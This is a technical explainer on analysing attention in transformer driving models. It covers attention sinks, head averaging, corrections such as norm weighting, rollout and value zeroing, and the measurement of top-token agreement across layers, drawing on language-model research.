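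This matters for driving models because their masks differ widely. A decoder that generates actions or motion tokens in order has a first position, as a language model does. A model that treats the scene as an unordered set has no first position, but a mask that confines some agent's token to itself might have a similar effect. To find candidates, an analyst can average the attention each key receives over all queries and many scenes. A token that ranks high regardless of what is happening on the road is suspect, but how much information it passes on depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight.

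Sinks also change in strength from layer to layer, and they do so differently in different models:

- In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found little attention on the first token in the initial layers, followed by a sudden jump around layer 2.
- *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes three phases: broadly spread attention in early layers, strong sinks in the middle, and sharply focused attention in late layers.
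- Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found nearly the opposite in DeepSeek-14B, where the first token's sink is weakest in the middle layers. Other tokens become sinks there and remain so for between 2 and 22 layers. Six of the 11 model families they examined have such secondary sinks.
- *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that sinks are much weaker in models with gated attention, which can scale down what attention passes on, and that these models have no clear middle phase.
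- In models that process images, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found image tokens with a lift above 100 in the first quarter of every model's layers, even in three models that it counts as free of sinks later on.

If a depth profile doesn't account for sinks, changes in it may therefore reflect changes in the sink. Suppose that in one layer a sink receives 0.60 of the ego's attention, the ego's own tokens 0.30 and other agents 0.10. In a later layer, the sink receives 0.20, the ego's tokens 0.60 and other agents 0.20. An analyst who counts the sink as part of the map will see the context share fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and conclude that attention has shifted back to the ego. Another who looks only at other agents will see their share double and conclude that the model now attends more to traffic. With the sink left out, the ego receives 75% and other agents 25% in both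 layers. Plotting the shares both with and without the suspected sink is safest, because leaving out a token that carries information would also distort the results.

### What averages over heads and tokens conceal

Sinks also make averages over heads hard to interpret. In each of three language models with about a billion parameters, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) classified 52% to 81% of heads as first-token heads, which strongly favour the first token. The heads that perform identifiable tasks are in the same layers. A layer's average may therefore mostly reflect heads that do little, and a change in the few other heads will barely affect it.

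Averaging across heads can also hide changes between layers. In a model with two heads per layer, both heads in the first layer might give other agents a share of 0.40, while in the last layer one gives them 0.75 and the other 0.05. The average is 0.40 in both layers, so the plot is flat, although one head now attends mainly to other agents and the other almost ignores them. Plotting each head as a separate point shows this difference. Joining the points for "head 1" across layers would be a mistake, because each layer learns its heads separately and the numbering is arbitrary.

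The same problem arises within a group of tokens. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that process images and pass written messages to one another. When the first model in the chain answers a question, its attention to image tokens as a group peaks in the middle layers, so comparing only the first and last layers would miss the main change. Within the group, attention to some tokens rises with depth, attention to others falls, and attention to a few peaks in the middle layers.

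The few peaking tokens matter a good deal for recognising objects. Yu and colleagues removed a quarter of the tokens of each kind in the middle layers and measured how well the model still recognised objects. The score fell from 85.2 to 79.4 when they removed rising tokens, to 78.3 when they removed falling ones, and to 52.9 when they removed peaking ones. Peaking tokens made up only 1.2% of the image tokens, so they barely affect the group's average curve.

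At a junction, the crossing car could be such a token. If attention to it peaks in the middle layers while attention to a row of parked cars rises steadily, the other-agent share will rise steadily too. Plotting a separate line for each agent, or at least for those whose paths cross the ego's, would show the middle-layer peak. Comparing which tokens rank highest in each layer is a related check, but it measures something different from the shares.

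### Does attention generally move from self to context?

Four models from different fields give some idea of whether the shift is common. *T-Graphormer* forecasts traffic speeds at hundreds of road sensors, and *EWAM* controls a robot arm. The third is the driving model that Song and colleagues examined. The fourth, from *Opportunities of Self Supervised Learning for GNSS* (Barbero and Ekambi, 2026), corrects satellite positioning errors caused by signals bouncing off buildings. Each of its tokens represents one satellite's signal at one moment.

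| Model | Queries | Early layers | Late layers | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T-Graphormer* | road sensors | no shared target | many sensors attend to one shared sensor more than to their own past | away from self |
| *EWAM* | action tokens | 10.6% on action tokens | 59.5% on action tokens | towards self |
| Song and colleagues | trajectory | 11.5% on the ego's state, history and route | 27.0% on the same | towards self |
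| Barbero and Ekambi | satellite signals | satellites high in the sky | the signal's own sector of the sky | towards self |

Only *T-Graphormer* reports a change in the expected direction, and its evidence is weak. It relies on heat maps and does not calculate attention shares. Averaged over all layers, sensors still attend most strongly to themselves. In the last layer, sensors attend to a shared target, which appears on the map as a single bright column. *T-Graphormer* interprets such columns as a sign that the model has identified important locations. That may be right, but an attention sink would also produce a bright column, since sensors in quite different places all attend to one token. One could test this by changing the readings from that sensor and checking whether the forecasts for the others change.

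*EWAM* provides the most thorough evidence. The share of attention on action tokens is already 39.1% in the middle ten layers, and it is highest in the last ten in all 50 tasks. Attention to predicted future frames overtakes attention to the current camera image at layer 13, or at layer 14 after correcting for the number of tokens. With that correction, the crossover still occurs in 49 of the 50 tasks.

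Another check is to compare a trained network with an early checkpoint, which addresses the problem seen in Scene Transformer, where the order of the layers alone produces a shift. In *EWAM*, action tokens can attend to the same groups in every layer, so the architecture does not determine how attention changes with depth. After 50 steps of a separate training run, action tokens attended to the current image at every depth, and the division between shallow and deep layers emerged only as training continued. The comparison is easy to run for any model whose training history is available.

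The share of attention that tokens receive is a poor guide to their importance. Video tokens in *EWAM*, which include the predicted frames, receive 14.1% of the attention in layers 0–9 and 15.3% in layers 20–29. Blocking them in the early layers lowered the robot's success rate by 0.8 percentage points, and blocking them in the late layers lowered it by 27.

In the driving model, the group that gains attention contains the car's own speed, recent positions and navigation instructions, all supplied as text. Other road users appear only in the images and in the explanation that the model writes. The explanation's share of attention goes from 17.1% to 21.1% and then to 19.4%. These figures don't measure attention to other road users separately, because an image token may show a car or an empty road, and a sentence in the explanation may describe either.

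The images, the explanation and the text about the ego together receive only 31% of the trajectory's attention in the shallow layer and 48% in the final one. The rest, which falls from 69% to 52%, goes to other text, which could well include a first-token sink. The gain for the ego's own information may therefore partly reflect a sink that weakens with depth. Another experiment better supports the conclusion that the model relies on this information. Song and colleagues trained a version without images or written explanations, and it planned as well as the full one, while a version without the text about the ego did much worse.

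The satellite model shows why the definition of "self" matters. Its encoder has four layers. The first two attend mostly to satellites high in the sky, and the next two to satellites near the horizon, where reflections are worse. The last of its two decoder layers attends strongly to the same sector of the sky as the signal it is correcting. That sector contains the signal itself, but also earlier signals from the same satellite and signals from other satellites nearby. Barbero and Ekambi averaged over heads and show one trained model picked at random, so the attention to the signal's own sector could be going to the signal itself or to its closest neighbours.

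None of the four studies measures the share of attention on other agents in the sense needed for the junction. The landing-time model for Incheon airport comes closer, but only individual scenes show its attention shifting towards other aircraft. In three of the four profiles above, attention shifts towards self in later layers, at least on a broad reading of "self". Depth therefore does not generally shift attention from self to context in transformers. Where such a shift does appear, the analyst still has to find out whether it comes from the masks, a sink or training.

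## Correcting attention weights for what they pass on

Even if the ego's attention moves to other cars in later layers, the ego's token may get little information from them. An attention weight only scales a value vector, which may be long or very short. The ego's residual stream also keeps its earlier contents whatever the weights are, and the feed-forward network can amplify a small addition or cancel a large one.

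Researchers developed the main corrections between 2020 and 2023, mostly on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Tests on current models are more recent, and few involve driving.

### Weighting by the length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the simplest correction, norm-weighted attention. It replaces the weight with the length, or norm, of the vector that the weight produces:

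contribution of token j to token i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here xⱼ is token j's current vector, W_V and b_V turn it into a value, and W_O maps the head's result back into the residual stream. The contribution is the weight times the length of the transformed value. The method assumes that a longer vector matters more, regardless of its direction.

This correction can reverse a ranking when there is a sink. The table reuses the weights from the earlier sink example and adds invented vector lengths. The sink's vector is a tenth as long as the others, which is realistic because *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that sinks in language models typically have value vectors 3 to 10 times shorter than normal.

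| The ego reads from | Weight | Length | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sink | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 13% |
| itself | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 65% |
| the crossing car | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 22% |

The crossing car has a sixth of the sink's weight but contributes more. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains more generally that a head's output can never be longer than the sum of these contributions, so a head that attends mainly to very short vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

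Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. The tokens that mark the end of a text segment receive a lot of attention but contribute little, because their vectors tend to be shortest where their weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of vector lengths was 22% of their average, so the correction changes most comparisons between ordinary words only modestly.

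Sinks don't always have short value vectors, though. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* measured sinks in models that process images and text. In four of these models, sinks hold 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they are strongest, but supply only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Editing the sinks' keys to stop them attracting attention changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention to the object in question by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same.

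In three Gemma-4 models, however, the sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate what their layers pass on. Most Gemma-4 layers can attend only to a limited stretch of the input, and image tokens act as sinks in those layers when the usual text token is outside that stretch. In one of these models, the same edit changed the output distribution more than a hundred times as much as it did in any of the first four models. An analyst who suspects a sink in a driving model should therefore measure the sink's value vectors before leaving it out.

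### Taking direction into account

The length of each contribution doesn't show whether contributions cancel out. If the crossing car adds 0.3 to one entry of the ego's vector and the parked car subtracts 0.3 from the same entry, each has a norm-weighted contribution of 0.3, but together they leave the vector unchanged.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add a term for direction. If oᵢ is the attention output for token i and vⱼ the transformed value of token j, the contribution is

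cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 if the value points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Contributions add up to 1, like attention weights, but some can be negative.

They compared the measures in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each measure, they ranked the tokens, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. With a good measure, zeroing the highest-ranked tokens should harm prediction, while zeroing the lowest-ranked ones should have little effect. Raw weights did worst, multiplying them by length helped, and adding direction helped most. This is good evidence that the correction identifies tokens that matter to language models. However, the main test left attention sinks in place, and nobody seems to have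 repeated it on a motion-prediction model.

The direction of a sink's value vector also suggests that sinks are not simply empty. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly against those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Shrinking this vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions steadily worse. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens.

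*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) zeroed the same kind of vector and concluded that it carries no useful content, but only for heads that give the first token over 75% of their attention. Both results may be right, because in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's analysis the cancellation is strongest when the sink receives well under 100% of the attention, and the 75% threshold may exclude many of those heads.

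Examining the outputs can also change how we interpret a whole layer. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* that attention in BERT's last layers goes mainly to full stops and commas, while the output vectors are most similar within each sentence. That similarity doesn't prove that words in a sentence exchange information, since two words that attend to the same full stop will also receive similar outputs.

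### Adding the residual stream and normalisation

So far the corrections cover only what attention delivers. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to the vector that attention adds to, and to the normalisation step that follows in BERT. They split each token's updated vector into two parts:

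- the context part, which is everything that attention brings in from other tokens
- the own part, which is what attention brings in from the token itself plus the vector that was already there

The context share is then ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖).

Normalisation divides the whole sum by its standard deviation, so Kobayashi and colleagues divide each part by that same number. The split is exact for a given input, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a token, because that would also change the standard deviation.

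The table gives the average context share in BERT as the analysis takes in more of the layer.

| What the analysis includes | Context share |
|---|---|
| attention weights | 97% |
| attention weights and value lengths | 85% |
| attention weights, averaged half and half with the token itself | 49% |
| value lengths and the residual stream | 22% |
| value lengths, the residual stream and normalisation | 19% |

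Each layer of BERT mostly preserves a token's existing representation, because the residual vectors are much longer than the vectors that attention adds. Attention weights alone make it seem as if the token takes almost everything from the surrounding tokens.

The 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for a driving model. The share was 37% in a very small version of BERT and 15% in a large one with many more layers, and most trajectory decoders are shallow. The share also depends on what a token starts with. Blanked-out words, which have no meaning of their own, take in more context in BERT's middle and later layers. The queries in MTR's decoder also start with no content, so they probably have a high context share in the first layer.

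Even small context shares add up across layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers replaced 19% of a token's vector with context, only about 8% of the final vector would have stayed at that token's position through every layer (0.81¹² ≈ 0.08). The "own part" in a late layer therefore consists largely of context from earlier layers, which this method cannot separate out.

### Rollout: tracing attention back to the input

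Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addresses this accumulation. It starts with A, the matrix of attention weights in one layer averaged over heads, in which row i shows how token i divides its attention. To represent the residual stream, it averages A with the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

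It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Each entry of R is the sum of the weights of all paths from one input token to one final token, where a path's weight is the product of its steps' weights.

An example network has two layers and two tokens, the ego and one other agent. In each pair of numbers, the first is the weight on the ego and the second is the weight on the other agent.

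| Row | Raw weights | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Ego, layer 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Other agent, layer 1 | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.15, 0.85) |
| Ego, layer 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.3) |

Information about the other agent can reach the ego's final vector by two paths. It can enter the ego's token in layer 1 and stay there, which gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. It can also stay in the other agent's token until the ego's token attends to that token in layer 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. The total is 0.325, far below the 0.6 given by the last layer's raw weights.

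Multiplying the raw weights without the identity would give 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50. So mixing in layer 1 accounts for the drop from 0.60 to 0.50, and the residual stream accounts for the further drop to 0.325.

The second drop depends on assuming that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. If attention supplied a fifth of each layer's output instead of half, the result would be 0.88 × 0.04 + 0.12 × 0.94 ≈ 0.15. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest that a fifth is closer than half to the true share for BERT. Rollout also leaves out value vectors, normalisation and the feed-forward part, so it would count a sink at its full weight.

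Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, ranked the words by how much this lowered the probability of the right answer, and compared that ranking with rankings by attention. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
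| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Raw weights do well only in the first layer, where each token still represents its original word. Rollout does best at the end of the model, where it has the most mixing between tokens to account for. But its advantage over raw weights almost disappeared in a second model, which judges whether film reviews are positive. In that test, raw weights and rollout both had correlations of about 0.1 with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word.

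### Rollout can create a shift by itself

Because rollout multiplies layers together, attention can appear to move from self to context with depth even when the weights are the same in every layer. Suppose both tokens give themselves a weight of 0.8 in every layer. Rollout gives the ego a self share of 0.90 after one layer, 0.82 after two and 0.76 after three.

With enough layers, rollout also becomes nearly the same for every attending token. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained models with 3 to 20 layers to estimate people's age from 72 health measurements, each with its own token. They averaged each model's rollout over the test data and found the two tokens whose rows differed most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.17 with 3 layers and about 0.000002 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed. At that depth, rollout for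 the ego would be practically the same as for a parked car, so it couldn't show which agents matter to the ego in particular.

Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout with a gradient-based estimate of each measurement's importance. The two methods' top six measurements overlapped by 50% to 78% on average, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Across all 72 measurements, the correlation between the two methods was close to zero. Rollout may therefore help find a few strong candidates, but an analyst can learn little from how it orders the remaining tokens.

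### Attention flow and the problem of decoders

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same averaged weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and an algorithm finds the maximum flow from an input token to a final one. In the two-token example, 0.1 can flow from the other agent's token through the ego's token and 0.3 through its own, so its flow is 0.4. The ego's flow is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The two flows add up to more than one because the algorithm computes each separately.

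On the verb task, flow correlated with blanking out better than rollout did in layers 2 to 4 (0.70 against 0.51 in layer 3), and about equally well in layers 5 and 6. But flow is slow to compute, because doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computing time by 16.

Abnar and Zuidema designed both methods for encoders without masks, so trajectory decoders need some changes:

- If a mask hides later tokens, early tokens score too high simply because more tokens can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.
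- In cross-attention, the analyst has to roll out the encoder first and multiply the decoder's weights by the result, because the encoder's tokens are already mixed.
- If a query starts empty, as in MTR, averaging with the identity gives half the credit in the first layer to a vector with no content.

Rollout also doesn't distinguish between outputs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout scores for an image classifier are the same whichever class the model predicts. If a planner computes speed and steering from the same ego token, rollout will give one ranking of agents for both, even if the crossing car affects only the speed.

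### Value zeroing: including the feed-forward part

Only value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), covers the whole layer. To measure how much token i takes from token j, the analyst does the following:

1. Run the layer normally and save token i's output vector, x̃ᵢ.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head, leaving all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
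3. Run the layer again, including the residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward part, to get a new output, x̃ᵢ⁻ʲ.
4. Compute the score Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ⁻ʲ, x̃ᵢ), which is zero if the direction of the vector hasn't changed.

The analyst keeps the attention weights fixed so that the score reflects only the loss of the crossing car. Deleting the car's token before the layer would also spread the ego's attention over the remaining tokens, and the score would include the effect of that change.

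A small example shows why the feed-forward part matters. Suppose one of its units computes max(0, u − 1), where u is the total evidence of a conflict ahead. The crossing car adds 0.9 to u and a lorry adds 0.2, so the unit outputs 0.1. Removing either vehicle brings u below 1, and the output falls to 0. Measured by length, the car's contribution is over four times the lorry's, but removing either one has the same effect on this unit.

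Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on grammar tasks in which one word determines the right answer. Raw attention in BERT highlighted that word less well than random scores did, whereas value zeroing highlighted it in every layer. They also combined the scores across layers by rollout and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlations for the original BERT and for a version trained further on the task were as follows.

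| Method | Original | Further trained |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Value lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value lengths, residual stream and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it is still weak. In the third row, the corrected scores do no better than raw weights, so including more of the layer doesn't necessarily give a better measure.

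Value zeroing leaves the residual stream intact, so the ego's score for itself covers only what it receives from itself through attention and is not comparable with the own part in Kobayashi and colleagues' method. Studies often rescale the scores to add up to one, as *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) does for each text. The unscaled scores are better for comparing layers, because after rescaling, a layer in which other agents barely change the ego's vector can look the same as one in which they change it greatly.

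### How self share and self contribution can diverge

The ego's self share can fall with depth while its own contribution rises. One reason is that the residual stream grows longer with each layer in many transformers. In the two-token example, the ego's raw weight on itself halves from 0.8 in the first layer to 0.4 in the second. For simplicity, we assume that all value vectors have length 1 and that the contributions to each part add up. If the ego's running vector has length 1 in the first layer, the ego's own part is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the context part is 0.2, so the ego contributes 90%. If the running vector has grown to length 10 by the second layer, the ego's own part is 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 and the context part is 0.6, so the ego contributes about 95%.

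A second reason is that the value vectors of different tokens can resemble one another. *Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) measured the cosine between each token's attention output and its own value vector in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The cosine was high and tended to increase with depth, meaning that much of what attention passed on resembled the token's own value vector. Zhai attributes this to each token's fairly high attention weight on itself and to the tendency of value vectors within a text to point in similar directions.

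An invented example separates the two causes. Let the ego's value vector be (1, 0) in both layers.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the ego | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weight on the other agent | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Other agent's value vector | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Attention output | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.86, 0.42) |
| Cosine with the ego's value vector | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The ego's self share halves, but its output becomes more like its own value vector, because the other agent's value vector has become similar to it. Although the weight on the other agent rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the output's second entry, which the ego couldn't have supplied, rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. But a high cosine between the output and the ego's value vector doesn't show where the information came from. In the late layer, 0.56 of the 0.86 in the output's first entry comes from the other agent.

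Zhai's remedy, exclusive self attention, removes the part of the output that lies along the token's own value vector:

zᵢ = yᵢ − (yᵢ · vᵢ) vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is the attention output and vᵢ is the token's own value vector. Language models trained this way scored higher on average over eight benchmarks, by 0.26 percentage points with 0.7 billion parameters, 1.03 with 1.3 billion and 1.36 with 2.7 billion. A network trained without this component evidently doesn't need it, presumably because the residual stream already carries the token's own information, but an ordinary network may still use it.

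The increase with depth may not be general. In an informal replication on three sizes of GPT-2, the cosine instead starts high, falls, and rises slightly at the end. The lowest point is about halfway through the small model and about 80% of the way through the medium and large ones. From the first layer to the last, the cosine falls in the small model, hardly changes in the medium one and rises in the large one. Model size, training data or the method of extracting the vectors could explain the difference from Zhai's result, so the cosine needs to be measured separately in a driving model.

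### No correction gives the effect on the output

All these methods describe how vectors combine inside the network, but they don't show whether the crossing car at the junction changes the plan. Suppose the car adds (0, 3) to the ego's final vector, a piece of lane adds (0.5, 0), and the model computes the planned speed from the first entry alone. The car's contribution is six times as long as the lane's, but removing it leaves the speed unchanged.

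Some researchers therefore combine a corrected weight with a separate measurement of causal effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) copies a head's output from one run into a run on a different input and measures how much the probability of a given answer changes. It then multiplies this change by the norm-weighted attention on each token. The change in probability measures the causal effect of the whole head, but the split among tokens depends on attention weights and vector lengths, so a high score for a token doesn't prove that the token produced the effect.

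Value zeroing comes closest to measuring the effect on the plan because it changes something in the network, but its score measures only how much the ego's vector changes in a single layer. To find the effect on the plan, the analyst must pass the altered vector through the remaining layers and compare the resulting trajectory with the original.

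## Testing whether the same tokens stay on top, and what that shows

An analyst can rank the tokens in each layer by raw or corrected attention score and compare the rankings. At the junction, the crossing car ranked high in both the first and last layers, which suggested to the analyst that the model had identified it early. But the rankings of two layers can match for reasons unrelated to the car, and in a scene with few agents they will often match by chance.

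### Measuring agreement between layers

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the number of tokens that are among the k most-attended in both layers. Many studies divide this number by k and report a percentage. The Jaccard index instead divides it by the number of distinct tokens in the two top-k lists, so layers that share m tokens have an index of m/(2k − m). Layers that share four of their top five tokens therefore have an overlap of 80% but a Jaccard index of 4/6, or about 0.67.

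Rank correlation compares the order of all the tokens. In a scene with 40 agents, most ranks concern agents that receive almost no attention, so noise in those ranks can lower the correlation. The correlation can also stay high when an important ranking changes. If two layers rank eight agents identically except that the crossing car and a parked car swap first and second place, Spearman's rank correlation is still 0.98, and the top five agents are the same. How often the top-ranked token is the same is therefore worth reporting separately.

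Research on faster language models often uses a measure that also reflects how much attention the tokens receive. Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Kascade*, take the k most-attended tokens in layer a and calculate how much of layer b's attention they capture:

recovered attention = (layer b's attention on layer a's top k) / (layer b's attention on its own top k)

In the first table for the junction, the first layer's top two tokens are the ego and the crossing car. The last layer gives these two a combined weight of 0.40 and gives its own top two 0.73, so the recovered attention is 0.40/0.73 = 0.55. A sink can inflate this measure, because if both layers give it most of their attention, the result will be close to 1 however they weight the other tokens.

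The analyst should compute agreement between layers for each scene and head before averaging. Many driving models list agents by distance, so the first position always holds the nearest car. Averaging the weights over scenes first would probably give the first few positions the most weight in every layer, even if the layers weight different cars most heavily in any single scene.

Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so the analyst also has to match them before comparing two layers. Deshmukh and colleagues match each head in a later layer to the most similar head in an earlier one. Their language model answered questions less accurately when they paired heads by number instead.

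### How much agreement chance produces

Suppose two layers each select their top k from n tokens at random. Each token on the first list has a probability of k/n of also being on the second, so the expected number of shared tokens is k²/n. For a top five, this is 25/n, so it depends strongly on the number of agents.

| | 40 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of shared agents | 0.6 | 3.1 |
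| Smallest possible number | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of sharing at least four | 1 in 3,700 | 29% |

Stability in small scenes therefore means little. To compare scenes of different sizes, an analyst can calculate how far the overlap exceeds chance as a fraction of the most it could:

corrected overlap = (shared tokens − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Sharing four of five agents gives 0.77 in the larger scene and 0.47 in the smaller one.

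Matching heads across layers raises the overlap expected by chance. If an analyst compares one head with eight heads in another layer and keeps the best match, random top fives from 40 agents will share about 1.7 agents on average instead of 0.6. The analyst should therefore estimate the chance level by applying the same matching procedure to shuffled rankings.

Even a correct chance level is easy to beat, because trained models don't spread attention at random. Suppose two layers each pick five agents at random from the ten nearest. They will share 25/10 = 2.5 agents on average, four times the chance level for 40 agents, even though the layers have only a preference for near agents in common. Ranking agents by distance alone gives a more demanding baseline. If that ranking matches the last layer's ranking as closely as the first layer's does, the overlap between layers is not evidence that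 the shared agents are relevant.

### The case for early identification, and its rivals

According to the early-identification reading, the first layers identify which agents matter, and later layers only need to process those agents. A layer can rank the crossing car above a parked car at the same distance only if its query and keys distinguish the two. The idea is reasonable because in MTR, each agent's token already includes a forecast of its motion when the decoder starts, so the first decoder layer could in principle compare the crossing car's path with the ego's destination.

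The reading would be most convincing if the first layer's ranking matched the last layer's far better than chance or distance predicts, and if the model planned equally well when later layers could attend only to the agents ranked highest in the first layer. Later layers would then add little to the selection.

Agreement between layers has at least four other possible explanations, each of which an analyst can test.

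| Explanation | Why the layers agree | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | A sink can rank first in many layers, whatever happens on the road. | Leave suspected sinks out of the rankings and measure agreement again. |
| Preference for near or frontal agents | These agents rank high in every layer, relevant or not. | Compare agents at the same distance and angle, only some of which will cross the ego's path. |
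| Persistent token features | A feature such as a vehicle's size can stay in the residual stream and attract attention in every layer. | Move the relevant agent and check whether the ranking follows. |
| Shared positional bias | Every layer favours certain places in the list of tokens. | Shuffle the tokens and check whether high ranks stay with the agents or with the places. |

Moving an agent usually changes its distance too, so swapping the motion of two vehicles is a cleaner test. Suppose a van is about to cross the ego's path while a car at the same distance turns away. The analyst makes the car cross and the van turn away, without changing their sizes or types. If the first layer identifies the relevant agent, the car should take the van's place in that layer's ranking. If the van stays on top in the first layer and only the last layer's ranking changes, early identification of the relevant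 agent does not explain why the two layers originally agreed.

Shuffling the agents is uninformative if the model treats them as an unordered set, because the attention weights then follow the agents automatically. It is useful if the model encodes each token's place in the list, but some change in the weights is likely even then, because the model has not trained on shuffled lists.

Stable rankings could also explain why averaged, maximum and last-layer attention scores perform similarly for LaneGCN, a motion-forecasting model. But their similar performance doesn't show why the rankings are stable.

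### Language models that reuse one layer's selection

The strongest evidence that early selection can be enough comes from language models that process very long texts. Comparing each new token with 100,000 earlier ones in every layer is slow, so some systems select a small set of tokens in one layer and reuse that set in other layers.

*Discovering the Gems in Early Layers* (Shi, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced GemFilter, which runs a text through a model's early layers and keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token. It then runs the whole model on only those tokens. In one example, GemFilter cut a text from 108,172 tokens to 100, and Llama 3.1 8B still answered a question about a single sentence hidden in the text. Because the second run starts afresh, information from the discarded tokens can't pass into the selected ones.

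Shi and colleagues also varied which layer selects the tokens. The table gives the average score over 14 long-text tasks when GemFilter keeps 1,024 tokens.

| Selecting layer (of 32) | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 |
| 12 | 28.0 |
| 13 | 34.5 |
| 19 | 34.1 |
| 25 | 33.9 |
| 31 | 30.0 |
| none (all tokens kept) | 36.7 |

"Early" here means layer 13, about 40% of the way through the model. Selecting tokens at layer 12 is barely better than selecting them at layer 7. On a passage-finding task, the score jumps from 43 at layer 12 to 92 at layer 13. The score also drops near the end, so the tokens that the last layers attend to most are not the most useful ones to keep. These results support the claim that a middle layer can find the relevant tokens, but not that the same tokens stay on top throughout.

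*TidalDecode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the overlap directly by recording the 256 most-attended tokens in each layer of Llama-3-8B on texts of 100,000 tokens. By chance, two layers would share fewer than one of these tokens on average. When the model selected tokens only once, in an early layer, the selection contained on average less than 20% of the top tokens of later layers. Selecting again at layer 13 raised this to almost 40%.

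Even so, with two selections of 128 tokens each, the model found a password hidden in the text in every test. Missing more than half of the later layers' top tokens evidently didn't matter for this task. On a broader set of eight tasks, the model averaged 32.9 with a selection of 4,096 tokens and 32.3 with full attention. But TidalDecode reads the original text with full attention and restricts attention only while generating the answer. The selected tokens may already contain information from the others, so this is weaker evidence than GemFilter's.

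### Where layers have to choose again

Many current language models are designed to attend to only a selection of earlier tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention gives each layer an indexer, a small scoring network that picks the 2,048 earlier tokens the layer may attend to. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some layers could reuse an earlier layer's selection instead of having their own indexers.

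They first measured overlap in a 47-layer model with 30 billion parameters, using texts of 200,000 tokens. Neighbouring layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens, but early and late layers shared at most 40%. The early-identification reading requires the first and last layers to agree, which high agreement between neighbours doesn't imply. An overlap of 40% is still far above the roughly 1% expected by chance at that length.

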